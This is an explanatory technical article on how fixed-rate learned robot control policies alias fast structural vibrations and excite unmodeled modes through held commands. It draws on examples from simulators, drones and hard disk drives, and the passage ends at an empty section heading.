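# Aliasing and the excitation of unmodeled fast dynamics by policies acting at a fixed control rate

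## Control loops, sampling and simulators: the background

About fifty times a second, a learned robot controller reads the robot's sensors, feeds the readings to a policy (a function, nearly always a neural network, that turns observations into commands) and sends the commands towards the motors. Meanwhile, the machine moves continuously. Its links bend, its belts stretch, and some of that motion is too fast for fifty readings a second to capture. Aliasing makes this fast motion look slow in the readings. Commands that change in jumps can also make the structure vibrate. Both effects have long been known in control engineering, but they are a particular problem for policies that learn in a simulator, because the usual simulators leave out the vibration.

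In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a policy in simulation to swing up a pendulum on a motorised cart. On the real cart, the policy's voltage commands went from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 20 milliseconds, and a plastic wheel broke in under two seconds.

Understanding a failure like that requires some knowledge of what connects a policy to a wheel, and of what a simulator substitutes for that connection.

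### From the sensor to the structure

*System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates for nearly every stage of one real machine, a 23.5 kg bicycle robot that hops and does front flips. The robot's main computer reads the joint encoders (angle sensors) and inertial sensors 1,000 times per second. The policy's control rate is 50 Hz, so it takes in the current observations and puts out a new target for each joint every 20 ms, which is its control interval.

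The policy does not choose the torque. That is the job of the low-level controller, a much faster loop inside each motor driver, which runs 8,000 times per second. For every joint except the driven wheel it computes

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

where τ is the torque, q the measured joint angle and q̇ its speed. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint to its target and the second like a damper, and the two gains k_p and k_d set their strengths. This is proportional-derivative (PD) control. It updates the torque 160 times for each decision of the policy, all 160 times with the same target. From the motors that throw the robot's weight about, the torque then goes through a planetary gearbox and a stiff timing belt to the structure.

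Other robots have similar ratios between these rates. *Mind the Phase* (2026) describes a Spot quadruped whose joint states arrive at about 333 Hz, with a new action on every sixth packet, or at about 55 Hz. In *ExtremControl* (2026), a 50 Hz policy runs on top of a 1,000 Hz PD loop on a humanoid. In all three machines, the sensors produce several or many readings for each policy decision.

The motor is a separate, imperfect stage in the control loop. Voltage drives current through a winding with resistance and inductance, and torque is proportional to the current. As Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) point out in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, this makes the motor a low-pass filter that passes slow torque commands intact but weakens and delays fast ones.

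A stage's bandwidth is the range of frequencies over which it responds effectively, and a joint's can be surprisingly small. *ExtremControl* sets the PD gains for a natural frequency of 10 radians per second, about 1.6 Hz, with no overshoot. With those gains alone, a joint follows its targets well up to roughly 1 Hz and lags behind anything faster, so the paper adds a velocity term to speed up the response. A joint's low bandwidth gives the structure only limited protection, because it describes the joint's motion and not the torque that bends the structure. The PD law turns a jump in the target into a jump in the torque command at the next inner-loop update.

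### Modes, and one joint as an example

Anything with mass and some springiness vibrates most readily at certain frequencies, and each such way of vibrating is called a mode. The simplest example is a mass m on a spring of stiffness k with a damper of coefficient c. Its natural frequency is √(k/m) / 2π and its damping ratio is ζ = c / (2√(km)). At ζ = 1 the mass returns to rest without overshooting, and at small ζ it rings. A force that oscillates at the natural frequency makes the motion grow until it is about 1/(2ζ) times as large as the same force would produce if applied slowly.

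The running example is a robot joint controlled by a 50 Hz policy, with a structural mode at 47 Hz and a damping ratio of 0.01. The mode amplifies a push at 47 Hz by a factor of 50. The peak is only about 1 Hz wide, and at 45 Hz the factor is about 12. After a single knock, the vibration loses about 6% of its amplitude per cycle. It takes a third of a second to fall to 37% of its initial amplitude, during which the policy makes 17 decisions.

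The joint is invented, but its frequency is ordinary. *Frequency Response Data-Driven Disturbance Observer Design for Flexible Joint Robots* (2025) reports a resonance between 10 and 20 Hz in a real arm, measured by applying a test torque containing many frequencies. The resonance shifted as the arm changed its pose. *Topology Optimization of Leg Structures for Construction Robots Based on Variable Density* (2025) gives computed frequencies of 72 Hz for the first bending mode of a construction robot's leg and 82 Hz for the next.

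The leg study concludes that resonance is unlikely because these frequencies lie above the leg's operating frequency. That is reasonable for excitation from the leg's strides, but it leaves out the computer, which may update the leg's command fifty times a second and so add frequencies near 50 Hz and its multiples.

The damping ratio of 0.01 is a harsher choice, since it represents a stiff structure with little friction. *Hardware-as-Regularization* (2026) reports that when a compliant arm was lifted and dropped, six of its seven joints rang at 1.6 to 3.2 Hz with damping ratios between 0.09 and 0.16. Those ratios mean amplification by a factor of about 3 to 6, so the example's factor of 50 is too high for a softer or more heavily damped robot.

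### Sampling, holding and the loop

Sampling means reading a continuous quantity at regular instants. The policy in the example samples every 20 ms, or at 50 Hz, so its Nyquist frequency, which is half the sampling rate, is 25 Hz. Each frequency below 25 Hz produces a distinct pattern of samples, but an oscillation above it produces the same pattern as some slower one. The 47 Hz mode is therefore indistinguishable from a 3 Hz sway in the policy's samples.

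The policy produces one command per joint every 20 ms, but the low-level controller needs a target at every moment. The usual solution is a zero-order hold, which keeps each command constant until the next one arrives. The resulting staircase signal lags a smooth version of the same command by 10 ms on average, half the control period, and its edges contain higher frequencies than one would expect from the policy's sequence of commands.

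When the sensor, policy, motor and structure form a closed loop, a vibration can sustain itself. The loop gain is the factor by which one pass around the loop multiplies a signal at a given frequency. Ignoring sampling for now, suppose the policy, PD loop and motor together return only 2% of a 47 Hz vibration as a push on the structure, and the structure's resonant mode multiplies that push by 50. The loop gain is then 1, and if the push arrives in step with the motion, the vibration never dies out. If more than 2% returns, the vibration grows until something saturates or breaks. The same 2% would be harmless at a frequency where the structure has no resonance.

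### What a simulator computes

A rigid-body simulator treats a robot as a set of unbendable pieces that joints connect. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of a simulator that many robot-learning groups use, gives the equation of motion as

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

Here v is the vector of joint velocities, M is the inertia the joints have to move, c is the forces from gravity and rotation, τ is the torques from the motors and from any springs or dampers in the model, and Jᵀf is the forces from contacts and joint limits. At each moment the program finds the position of every piece, computes M and c, solves for the contact forces, and divides by M to get the accelerations.

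The joint coordinates determine what can move in the model. An example arm in the manual has 13 degrees of freedom: three for a ball joint, four for hinges and six for a loose object. None of them represents bending of the upper arm, so the upper arm cannot bend in this model.

A simulator computes motion from accelerations in small time increments of length h, called the physics step. The standard method, semi-implicit Euler, adds h times the acceleration to the velocity and then h times the new velocity to the position.

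The physics step is usually shorter than the control interval. In Isaac Lab, a widely used training framework, the control interval is the physics step multiplied by a whole number called the decimation (*Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_env*). The loop takes one action from the policy and applies it at every physics step in the interval, then computes the next observations. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) lists typical settings for four robots, all with a 50 Hz policy. Three take four physics steps of 5 ms per decision, and the fourth takes ten steps of 2 ms. A finer physics step makes the simulated motion more accurate, but the policy still gets only one set of observations per control interval.

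The PD loop on Bokser and colleagues' robot runs at 8 kHz, but in their simulation it runs at 200 Hz. A policy can therefore be trained with one low-level controller and deployed with another that runs forty times faster.

### How a fast mode goes missing

Most often, the simulator's equations never included the fast dynamics. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), most robot simulators assume perfectly rigid bodies and joints, while real links and frames can bend or vibrate under load. Bao and colleagues note that simulators also often model motors as perfect sources of torque, with no lag and no limit on how fast the torque can change. For the example joint, such a model has an angle and an inertia but nothing that could vibrate at 47 Hz.

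Varying the parameters of such a model does not add what it leaves out. Domain randomisation, the standard way to make a policy robust, trains it on many simulated machines whose masses, frictions and other parameters differ at random, but every one of them is still rigid. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports a test of humanoid walking policies in which each joint had a spring that was absent during training. At a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second, the policies from two of three training runs with ordinary randomisation collapsed, and the third made no headway. A policy trained under random torques that depended on the robot's state still managed 0.36 metres per second. The springs changed the load on the joints rather than adding a lightly damped vibration, so the test is more relevant to missing forces in general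 than to a 47 Hz mode.

Even if a modeller does add the bending, as an extra joint with a stiff spring, the solver can fail to reproduce it. MuJoCo gives the longest step at which an explicit method stays stable as roughly 2/ω, where ω is the highest natural frequency in the model in radians per second. For 47 Hz that is 6.8 ms. A 5 ms step is just within this limit, but it leaves little more than four steps per cycle, and with semi-implicit Euler the simulated joint would oscillate at about 53 Hz. With 2 ms steps it would oscillate at 47.7 Hz. An explicit simulation of this joint would be unstable at 60 steps per second, the default physics rate that NVIDIA's *Tips* gives for its Isaac Sim simulator.

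Implicit methods avoid the blow-up by evaluating the spring force at the end of the step. In September 2026, MuJoCo gained an integrator that does this. The drawback is numerical damping, a loss of vibration caused by the arithmetic rather than by friction. With 5 ms steps, the basic implicit method reduces the amplitude of a 47 Hz vibration by about 90% in one control interval, compared with about 6% in the real joint.

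NVIDIA advises users who see high-frequency vibration in simulation to raise the physics rate or add armature, which is the motor's rotor inertia reflected through the gears to the joint. The advice is sensible, because real gearboxes do contribute this inertia and the vibration is often an artefact. But following it suppresses the fast mode in simulation whether or not the real robot vibrates.

Finally, the policy can fail to observe the mode even when the equations include it and the solver preserves it. With the extra joint and 2 ms steps, the simulated structure shakes at very nearly the right frequency. However, Isaac Lab's loop returns observations only after every tenth step, so the vibration appears to the policy as a slow sway. A training penalty on shaking will also miss the vibration if it uses the same once-per-decision readings.

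The same problem can occur on the real robot. A computer that reads its sensors at 1,000 Hz has a Nyquist frequency of 500 Hz, so it can capture a 47 Hz vibration. A policy that takes every twentieth reading unfiltered samples at only 50 Hz, which is too slow to capture the vibration. The policy's input therefore depends on whether and how the readings in between are used. In *ExtremControl*, a filter smooths the measured joint angles at 1,000 Hz for use in the policy's observations.

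An engineer can tell these cases apart with two simple checks. Logging the simulated joint at every physics step, instead of once per decision, reveals a vibration that the slower sampling masked. Shortening the physics time step reveals one that the solver was damping or shifting in frequency. If neither check shows a vibration, even after a sharp knock to the joint, the simulator's equations don't include the mode, and it will first appear on the hardware.

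## Aliasing: how a fast vibration looks slow to a policy

The example joint vibrates at 47 Hz, and the policy reads its angle 50 times per second. The joint completes 47/50 = 0.94 of a cycle between readings, so at each reading it is 0.06 of a cycle further back in its swing than at the previous one. These backward steps add up to a full cycle after about 17 readings, or a third of a second, so the readings trace a smooth sway at 3 Hz.

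### The folding rule

The same argument works for any frequency. Let the vibration be A cos(2πft + φ), with amplitude A, frequency f and starting phase φ, and let f_s be the sampling rate. Reading number k comes at time k/f_s, so its value is

x_k = A cos(2πk f/f_s + φ)

Adding f_s to f adds k full turns to the angle and leaves every reading as it was. So does subtracting f_s, or any whole multiple of it. The result can be negative, as in 47 − 50 = −3 Hz, but a cosine has the same value at an angle and at minus that angle, so a negative frequency gives the same readings as the positive one with the phase reversed. The apparent frequency is then

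f_apparent = |f − N f_s|

where N is the whole number that makes the result smallest. In words, it is the distance from the true frequency to the nearest multiple of the sampling rate. At 50 samples per second, vibrations at 47 Hz and 53 Hz both look like 3 Hz, and so do vibrations at 97 Hz and 103 Hz. The amplitude comes through intact: a vibration of 0.1° at 47 Hz becomes an apparent sway of 0.1° at 3 Hz.

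Aliasing is also called folding because the apparent frequency starts to fall once the true frequency passes the Nyquist frequency. With 50 Hz sampling, as the true frequency rises from 25 to 50 Hz, the apparent frequency falls from 25 Hz to zero, then rises again. In *Computer Control*, Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén add a 0.9 Hz disturbance to a square wave and sample the sum once per second. The samples show the square wave with a slow 0.1 Hz ripple that was not in the original signal.

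A vibration at exactly 50 Hz completes one full cycle between readings, so every reading has the same value, A cos φ. This adds a constant offset to the policy's input, anywhere between −A and +A depending on where in the cycle the readings fall. OpenModelica's example model *Aliasing* lets a user try this with a 10 Hz sine wave. The wave looks like 10 Hz when sampled every 0.002 seconds, a flat line when sampled every 0.1 seconds, and a 1 Hz wave when sampled every 0.0909 seconds (11 samples per second).

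Vibrations at frequencies close to the sampling rate are nearly as misleading. A 49.9 Hz vibration appears to have a period of ten seconds, so over a second or two it is hard to distinguish from slow drift in the sensor's calibration.

### What the policy does with the false sway

A policy trained in a rigid simulator does not learn to ignore a 3 Hz signal. In training, every 3 Hz pattern in its observations came from a real 3 Hz motion, and a balancing or walking robot has to counter motions near that frequency to stay upright. So the policy moves its target against the apparent sway, and the joint starts to move at 3 Hz because it can at least partly follow slow targets.

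Suppose the joint vibrates by 0.1° at 47 Hz, and the policy perfectly cancels the apparent 3 Hz motion by adding a real 3 Hz motion of the same size in the opposite direction. The vibration and the added motion cancel at every sampling instant, so the policy's readings go to zero. Between samples they don't cancel, and the joint now swings by up to 0.2°. A weaker response also adds motion, but less of it.

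Wang and Chen, in *A Spectral Analysis of Feedback Regulation near and beyond Nyquist Frequency*, measured this on a motorised mirror that steers a laser. Their controller read the mirror's encoder at 10 kHz, and they shook the mirror at 7 kHz, which looks like 3 kHz at that rate. They switched on an extra controller designed to remove the apparent 3 kHz vibration. The sampled error fell close to zero, but a second recording at four times the sampling rate showed that the real motion had grown. The 7 kHz part went from 0.028 to 0.054 on the sensor's scale, and the 3 kHz part from 0.024 to 0.054. The mirror moved about twice as much as it would have under the disturbance alone (+6.2 dB).

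When they shook the mirror at a true 3 kHz instead, the same method reduced the 3 kHz component from 0.077 to 0.023. A 4 kHz disturbance was also amplified by 5.9 dB, even though it is below the Nyquist frequency and causes no ambiguity, because the correction itself created motion at 6 kHz.

Chen and Xiao's *Multirate Forward-model Disturbance Observer for Feedback Regulation beyond Nyquist Frequency* supports this with simulations of a precision stage sampled at 2,640 Hz under a 2,376 Hz disturbance. The extra controller cut the spread of the sampled error from 17.3 to 0.6 but raised the spread of the true error from 15.7 to 21.0. Across four disturbance frequencies above the Nyquist frequency, the true error rose to between 120% and 165% of its value without the extra controller. Chen and Xiao warn that such hidden vibration adds to fatigue and can cause hardware to fail.

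Both studies use controllers with extremely high gain at one chosen frequency. A neural network policy will usually respond less strongly, so the doubling is probably close to the worst to expect from this mechanism alone. The result about the samples still applies to such a policy, so anyone who judges it by its own 50 Hz observations can see a disturbance shrink while the machine shakes more.

### Encoders, velocities, inertial sensors and cameras

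How badly a channel aliases depends on what it measures and on what happens to the readings before the policy gets them.

A joint encoder measures an angle at an instant, without smoothing, so the folding rule applies directly. But an encoder on the motor shaft may measure only part of a vibration on the far side of a flexible belt, while one on the link measures all of it.

Aliasing is a worse problem for velocity than for position, and its effect depends on how the robot computes velocity. If the policy's software takes the difference between successive 50 Hz angles, the false velocity matches the false position. For a vibration of 0.1° at 47 Hz, both correspond to a 3 Hz sway with a peak speed of about 1.9° per second. Many robots instead compute velocity in a fast loop, say at 1,000 Hz, and pass on the latest value. That value is nearly correct for the instant, so it peaks near the joint's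 true peak speed of about 29.5° per second. The policy then gets a 3 Hz position signal of 0.1° together with a 3 Hz velocity signal about 16 times too large to match it.

The velocity readings also have the wrong sign. Because 47 Hz is just below the 50 Hz sampling rate, they are positive when the position readings are falling. At 53 Hz the signs agree, but the velocity is about 18 times too large. No rigid joint can move like that, so such a combination never occurs in training and the policy's response to it is hard to predict.

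Inertial sensors are the most exposed to aliasing because, for a given amplitude, acceleration grows with the square of frequency. A frame that vibrates by only 0.1 mm at 47 Hz has a peak acceleration of 8.7 m/s², almost that of gravity. If this signal is aliased to 3 Hz, the same acceleration would correspond to a sway of 25 mm.

Drones have this problem constantly, because their motors and propellers shake the frame that carries the sensor. *Measuring Vibration with IMU Batch Sampler*, from the manual for the widely used open-source autopilot ArduPilot, gives the example of a small copter whose motors reach 600 Hz at full throttle. Sampled at 1 kHz, that vibration appears at 400 Hz, and no later filter can separate it from a real 400 Hz signal. Some autopilots therefore sample at 8 kHz and average the samples down to a lower rate. The PX4 autopilot's *filter tuning* describes filtering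 at the sensor's full rate, commonly 8 kHz.

Any later reduction in the sampling rate can bring aliasing back. The flight system in *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (2026) samples its inertial sensor at 1,200 Hz but has the bandwidth to pass on only 120 readings per second. It filters the signal before reducing the rate to keep airframe vibration from aliasing, and the paper reports that this improves motion estimates at high speed. In *REFLEX* (2026), a learned policy for recovering a quadrotor after collisions gets its inertial signals through the autopilot's standard low-pass filters at 30 and 25 Hz, and the training simulation reproduces those filters.

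Cameras sample slowly enough to alias almost any structural vibration. At 30 frames per second, a joint vibrating at 47 Hz appears to shake at 13 Hz, the difference between 47 Hz and the nearest multiple of the frame rate, 60 Hz. Motion blur weakens the vibration in the image, but with a 10 ms exposure about two-thirds of the 47 Hz amplitude remains. A faster camera helps only if the rest of the system can run fast enough to use the extra frames. Chen and Xiao mention a laser-cladding system whose camera took 800 frames per second but whose control loop ran at only 30 Hz because the image processing took so long.

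One vibration can thus appear as two unrelated motions, at 3 Hz and 13 Hz, to a policy that uses both an encoder and a camera.

### Telling aliasing from other faults

By the folding rule, changing the sampling rate shifts the apparent frequency of an alias, while a real 3 Hz sway stays at 3 Hz. The direction of the shift shows whether the vibration is above or below the sampling rate.

| True frequency | Apparent at 50 samples/s | Apparent at 52 samples/s | Apparent at 60 samples/s |
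| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 Hz | 3 Hz | 3 Hz | 3 Hz |
| 47 Hz | 3 Hz | 5 Hz | 13 Hz |
| 50 Hz | 0 (constant offset) | 2 Hz | 10 Hz |
| 53 Hz | 3 Hz | 1 Hz | 7 Hz |

The test is cleanest when only the recording rate changes. Speeding up the policy also changes the loop's delay, which can shift the frequency of a real oscillation that the loop sustains. If the robot logs its sensors at 1,000 Hz, an engineer can avoid this by thinning the same log to 50 and then to 52 readings per second. If a motor causes the vibration, changing the motor's speed also works. On the small copter, speeding the motor up from 500 to 600 Hz lowers the apparent frequency from 500 to 400 Hz.

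Sensor noise is spread over many frequencies, so it has no single peak that could move. It also remains when the motors are off and the joint is clamped, whereas a structural vibration dies away.

Delay shifts a signal in time without changing its frequency. Too much delay can make a control loop oscillate, but that oscillation is real and appears at the same frequency in a log sampled at a high rate. An engineer can measure the delay by commanding a slow, known motion and timing the lag in the readings.

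Uneven sampling intervals, which show up in the sensor's time stamps, distort an aliased signal more than a truly slow one. A reading that comes 1 ms late is off by 17° of phase at 47 Hz but by only 1° at 3 Hz, so uneven timing blurs the alias but barely affects a real 3 Hz sway. A steady clock with a slightly wrong rate has the subtler effect of shifting the alias's frequency. If the nominal 50 Hz is really 49.5 Hz, the false sway appears at 2.5 Hz instead of 3 Hz.

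Saturation is the fault most easily confused with aliasing, because fast vibration causes both. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), propeller vibration pushed a racing drone's accelerometer past its 16 g limit. The drone's learned policy ran at 1,000 Hz, but a high control rate doesn't help when the sensor saturates. The team fixed the problem by putting soft gel pads under the flight controller. Raw readings stuck at the sensor's maximum indicate saturation.

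Drone forum threads show how hard aliasing is to diagnose in practice. In *YoYo auto missions*, a user described a survey drone that repeatedly stopped, climbed at full throttle and fell back to its planned altitude. Someone replied that the cause was aliasing from vibration and suggested comparing the vertical readings of the drone's two accelerometers. This check is reasonable because the same vibration produces different aliases in sensors with different sampling rates. In *Excessive vibration during manual flight*, pturcotte described a violent altitude flyaway and got a similar diagnosis.

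Aliasing could make a drone climb rapidly at full throttle. A vibration near a multiple of the sampling rate looks like a steady acceleration, and a false 0.5 m/s² adds up to a velocity error of 5 m/s in ten seconds. But ArduPilot's *Vibration Failsafe* attributes the same symptom to saturated accelerometers. In a third case, *Altitude Mode*, the drone's software estimated a descent while the drone was visibly climbing, and added thrust to stop the supposed descent. The post does not establish the cause. Without logs at the raw sensor rate, none of these cases is firm evidence of aliasing.

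### Hard disk drives, where only samples exist

A hard disk drive can measure the position of its read/write head only when a position mark on the disk passes under the head. Robot designers can usually get faster readings if they want them, but adding marks to a disk leaves less room for data. The drive in *Adaptive Rejection of Periodic Disturbances Acting on Linear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2016) turns 120 times per second and gets 348 readings per turn, or 41,760 per second. Older drives got far fewer. Engineers also can't filter the position signal before sampling, because there is no continuous signal to filter.

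The drive's structure is as lightly damped as the example joint. In *Disturbance Suppression beyond Nyquist Frequency in Hard Disk Drives*, Atsumi fits a model with six vibration modes between 4,100 and 9,800 Hz and damping ratios of 0.01 to 0.03. Three of the six modes lay above the drive's Nyquist frequency of 6,500 Hz. Atsumi notes that the drive reads and writes user data between the position marks, where the controller has no measurements.

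*Analysis of Unobservable Oscillations in Sampled-Data Positioning Systems* (Atsumi and Messner, 2012) defines an index for the hidden part of a vibration, based on that part's root-mean-square size. The index depends on the sampling frequency, the vibration's frequency and the number of samples in the measurement. The number of samples matters because a vibration just off the sampling rate looks constant in a short record and appears as a slow wave only in a long one. A vibration at exactly the sampling rate looks constant however long the record is.

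Conventional drives use filters that keep the controller from responding at the resonances. According to Atsumi, this prevents instability but does not reduce existing vibration. To reduce it, a controller has to push against the true motion. Atsumi shows that this requires the command to have a much larger effect on the head at the true frequency than at all the other frequencies that produce the same samples.

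In Atsumi's experiment, the disturbance was at 7,000 Hz, which looks like 6,000 Hz at the drive's 13,000 samples per second. The controller updated its command twice per reading and had a filter that peaked at 7,000 Hz. Its calculated effect at 7,000 Hz was 3.11, compared with a total of 0.11 at the other frequencies. Measurements at double the normal sampling rate confirmed that the head vibrated less, though Atsumi plots the reduction without giving a percentage.

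Sometimes the resonance itself meets this condition. *HDD Servo Control Technologies*, by Yamaguchi and Atsumi, describes a drive with 6,516 samples per second and a resonance at 4,100 Hz, which appears near 2,400 Hz in the samples. They timed the controller's response at 2,400 Hz so that its push would oppose the real 4,100 Hz motion. Because the structure responds so strongly at its resonance, an ordinary controller with one command per reading was enough to reduce the vibration. The result is again shown as traces.

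Wang and Chen found that such controllers make things worse, but their finding applies to machines that respond weakly at high frequencies, where nearly all of the correction comes out as slow motion. The disk arm responded strongly at the vibration frequency, and its designers knew that frequency and how to time the correction. The example joint also has a strong resonance, at 47 Hz, so a 50 Hz policy could in principle damp it. With the wrong timing, though, the same push would strengthen the vibration, and a policy trained in a rigid simulator could get the timing right only by luck.

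Chen and Xiao's remedy requires the controller to know the disturbance's frequency in advance. It can then use the last two readings alone to calculate the value halfway to the next reading. If the joint's last two readings are 0.93 and 1.00, the value 10 ms later is −0.98 for a 47 Hz vibration and +0.98 for a real 3 Hz sway. With the right frequency and a model of the machine, Chen and Xiao cut the error by more than 91% in every case they simulated.

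*Hypertracking and Hyperrejection* (Yamamoto, Yamamoto and Nagahara, 2022) generalizes this, showing that a controller can follow or reject a signal above the Nyquist frequency if it is designed with a suitable model of the signal's source. In one example, a system sampled once per second follows a 0.75 Hz wave, although the samples fit a 0.25 Hz wave equally well. The design allows the output to lag by four seconds, and it tolerates errors in the model only if that lag is a whole number of the wave's periods (here, three). The approach therefore works for a vibration with a known, steady frequency, but it is much less promising for a robot arm whose resonance shifts with its pose.

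The drive's own commands can also start the vibration. To move the head to another track, the controller sends a sequence of acceleration commands through a zero-order hold. In *Analysis of Residual Vibrations beyond the Nyquist Frequency*, Atsumi and Messner (2011) found that these commands excited a resonance near the sampling frequency while the head was settling on its new track, and confirmed this on a real drive. Vibration in that range is a problem because the commands easily excite it but it barely appears in the readings. The paper recommends choosing a sampling frequency well away from any resonance.

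That choice is not always available. Atsumi and Messner (2014), in *Compensating for ZOH-Induced Residual Vibrations in Head-Positioning Control of Hard Disk Drives*, warn that the leftover vibration may destroy user data. Their method updates the command several times per reading and removes the harmful frequencies before the command reaches the motor. This reduced the vibration in simulation and in experiments on a drive. The method requires knowing the resonance's frequency in advance, but not measuring the vibration.

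## How a policy's commands excite fast vibrations

Most policies send commands to their robots through a zero-order hold, which also shakes the head of a disk drive. How much the hold shakes a robot depends on which frequencies the hold's staircase-shaped output contains and how strongly the robot's structure responds to them.

### What a held command contains

Take a policy that outputs one number per joint every T = 20 ms. Suppose for now that this number is a push on the structure, as it is for policies that command torque directly. If successive commands follow a sine wave of frequency f₀, the staircase contains f₀ and also a series of images, one on each side of every multiple of the control rate: 50 − f₀, 50 + f₀, 100 − f₀ and so on. The hold multiplies each component by

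|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|

where f is the frequency of that component. This gain is close to 1 for slow commands, 0.64 at the Nyquist frequency of 25 Hz and zero at exactly 50 Hz. Above 50 Hz it never exceeds 0.22.

*Sampled-Data Systems*, a textbook chapter that derives the formula, calls the images "impostors". It treats the component at the original frequency as the most important because the machine driven by the hold usually responds weakly to high frequencies. This assumption is fair for a rigid joint, whose motion under a given force falls with the square of the frequency, but it fails near a resonance.

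The roughest command a 50 Hz policy can produce flips between +1 and −1 at every step. This makes a 25 Hz square wave, with components of 1.27 at 25 Hz, 0.42 at 75 Hz and 0.25 at 125 Hz. (The first exceeds 1 because the image at 50 − 25 Hz has the same frequency as the command and adds to it.) With a damping ratio of 0.01, a mode at 25 Hz would swing to about 64 times its static deflection, meaning its deflection under a steady push of 1, and a mode at 75 Hz to about 21 times. The example joint's mode is at 47 Hz, where this command has no component. The mode amplifies the 25 Hz component by a factor of only 1.4, and the joint swings to about twice its static deflection.

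A smooth 3 Hz sine command of amplitude 1 has its first image at 50 − 3 = 47 Hz, exactly on the mode. The hold leaves only 6.3% of the command's amplitude there, but the mode amplifies it 50 times, so the joint vibrates at about 3.2 times its static deflection, more than it does under the roughest command.

The timing of the edges explains why. Each edge of the staircase jolts the structure, which completes 0.94 of a vibration cycle before the next edge. Identical jolts would therefore slip out of phase with the vibration by 0.06 of a cycle each time. But the 3 Hz command also advances by 0.06 of a cycle per control step, so its edges change size and direction at the rate that keeps them in phase with the vibration.

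The command's image has to be close to the resonant frequency to excite a strong vibration. A 4 Hz command, whose image is at 46 Hz, produces a vibration of 1.8 times the static deflection, and a 2 Hz command produces 0.9 times. The vibration also takes time to build, reaching 63% of its final size after one cycle of the 3 Hz command and about 95% after one second, so a repeated motion such as a gait is a greater risk than a single gesture.

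A steadily rising command goes up in equal steps, so its unwanted frequency content is at exactly 50 Hz and its multiples. By the folding rule, the resulting vibration appears as a constant offset in the policy's readings.

### What the inner loop passes on

Most robot policies command position targets instead. The limited bandwidth of the PD loop beneath them weakens the images. Running that loop fast does not smooth the staircase, because the target still jumps fifty times per second.

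*Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) models such a joint as a single mass driven by the PD torque. In this model, the joint acts as a low-pass filter. It follows the frequency components of the staircase below its natural frequency, which rises with k_p, and responds less and less to components further above it.

Suppose the target swings by ±5° at 3 Hz, the PD gains allow no overshoot, and the joint's motion shakes a flexible link with the 47 Hz mode. The vibration then depends strongly on the stiffness of the loop:

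| Natural frequency of the PD loop | Share of the 47 Hz image that reaches the joint | Vibration of the link at 47 Hz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 Hz | 0.1% | 0.02° |
| 10 Hz | 4% | 0.7° |
| 30 Hz | 29% | 4.6° |

These figures are only rough estimates because they ignore the link's reaction on the motor. The softest loop nearly eliminates the problem, but it also passes only 22% of the 3 Hz motion that the policy commanded. Raising the gains to track that motion accurately also lets the images through.

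### Forced vibration and instability

The commands considered so far do not depend on feedback. They produce a forced vibration, which grows only until damping removes energy as fast as the command supplies it. Halving the command halves the vibration. When the command stops changing, the vibration in the example joint falls by 95% in one second.

An instability can start without any rhythm in the command. *Self-oscillation* (2011) defines this kind of motion as one in which the oscillation controls the timing of the force that drives it. Its example is the Tacoma Narrows bridge, whose twisting shaped the vortices in the wind that twisted it further. On a robot, the policy's reaction supplies the driving force. A small vibration changes the sensor readings, the readings change the command, and the command pushes the structure at the moment that enlarges the vibration.

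Balas (1981), in *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis*, described the mechanism for a proposed solar power satellite, a structure too large and flexible for any onboard computer to model all its modes. The controller's commands excite the modes that its model leaves out, which Balas calls control spillover. Those modes also contribute to the sensor readings, which is observation spillover. Together, the two create a feedback loop through the unmodeled modes, and this loop can be unstable. Without observation spillover, the commands could still excite these modes, but the policy could not amplify the vibration by reacting to it.

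Freezing the command stops both kinds of vibration, so an engineer can't use it to tell which one is present. A better test is to record the commands that the policy produces in simulation and send them to the real joint with the policy disconnected. If the joint shakes, the commands alone are enough to cause the vibration. If it shakes only when the policy is reading the sensors, the feedback is responsible.

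Bronars and colleagues came close to running this test. They trained reaching policies in simulation for a grid of PD gains and ran them on a real Franka arm. With gains that were both stiff and heavily damped, the main failure was high-frequency oscillation, even when training had varied the simulator's parameters by up to 10%. The PD loop was stable under smooth commands, and the oscillation appeared only when the policy closed the loop.

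This suggests instability but doesn't prove it, since a policy's commands can be rougher than a smooth test signal. A formula in the same paper adds some support. If the policy makes random, independent errors of variance σ², the variance of the joint's position error is σ²k_p / (2k_d), so more damping should reduce forced shaking. But on the real arm, Bronars and colleagues found that the gap between simulated and real motion grew with k_d as well as with k_p. Feedback explains the growth with k_d better than random errors do, although each gain setting had its own policy, and some of those policies may have been rougher.

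### The policy's gain

At a loop gain of 1, a vibration sustains itself only if the signal returns in step with it. Feedback that opposes a motion already shifts the signal by half a cycle, so the rest of the loop has to delay it by another half cycle, or 180°. In a simple loop, the vibration grows if the gain is above 1 at the frequency where the rest of the loop lags by 180°.

A neural network's gain depends on its operating point. Near that point, a small change in the observations changes the command by approximately J times that change, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. One can measure it by changing an input slightly. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) shifts the observed position of an object by 5 mm in each direction and records how the policy's action changes. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying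 Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) penalises the Jacobian in training.

A policy differs from a fixed gain in three ways. First, its Jacobian changes from state to state, so a robot can be stable in one pose and shake in another. Second, if the policy takes in several past readings, its gain depends on frequency. The difference between the last two readings is 0.37 times the amplitude of a 3 Hz signal but twice that of a 25 Hz signal. Third, limits on the action flatten the response, so the object-position study leaves out states where the action is close to its limit. On a robot, this flattening can make a growing vibration level off at a fixed size, because the average gain drops as more of each swing hits the limit.

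### The small-gain condition

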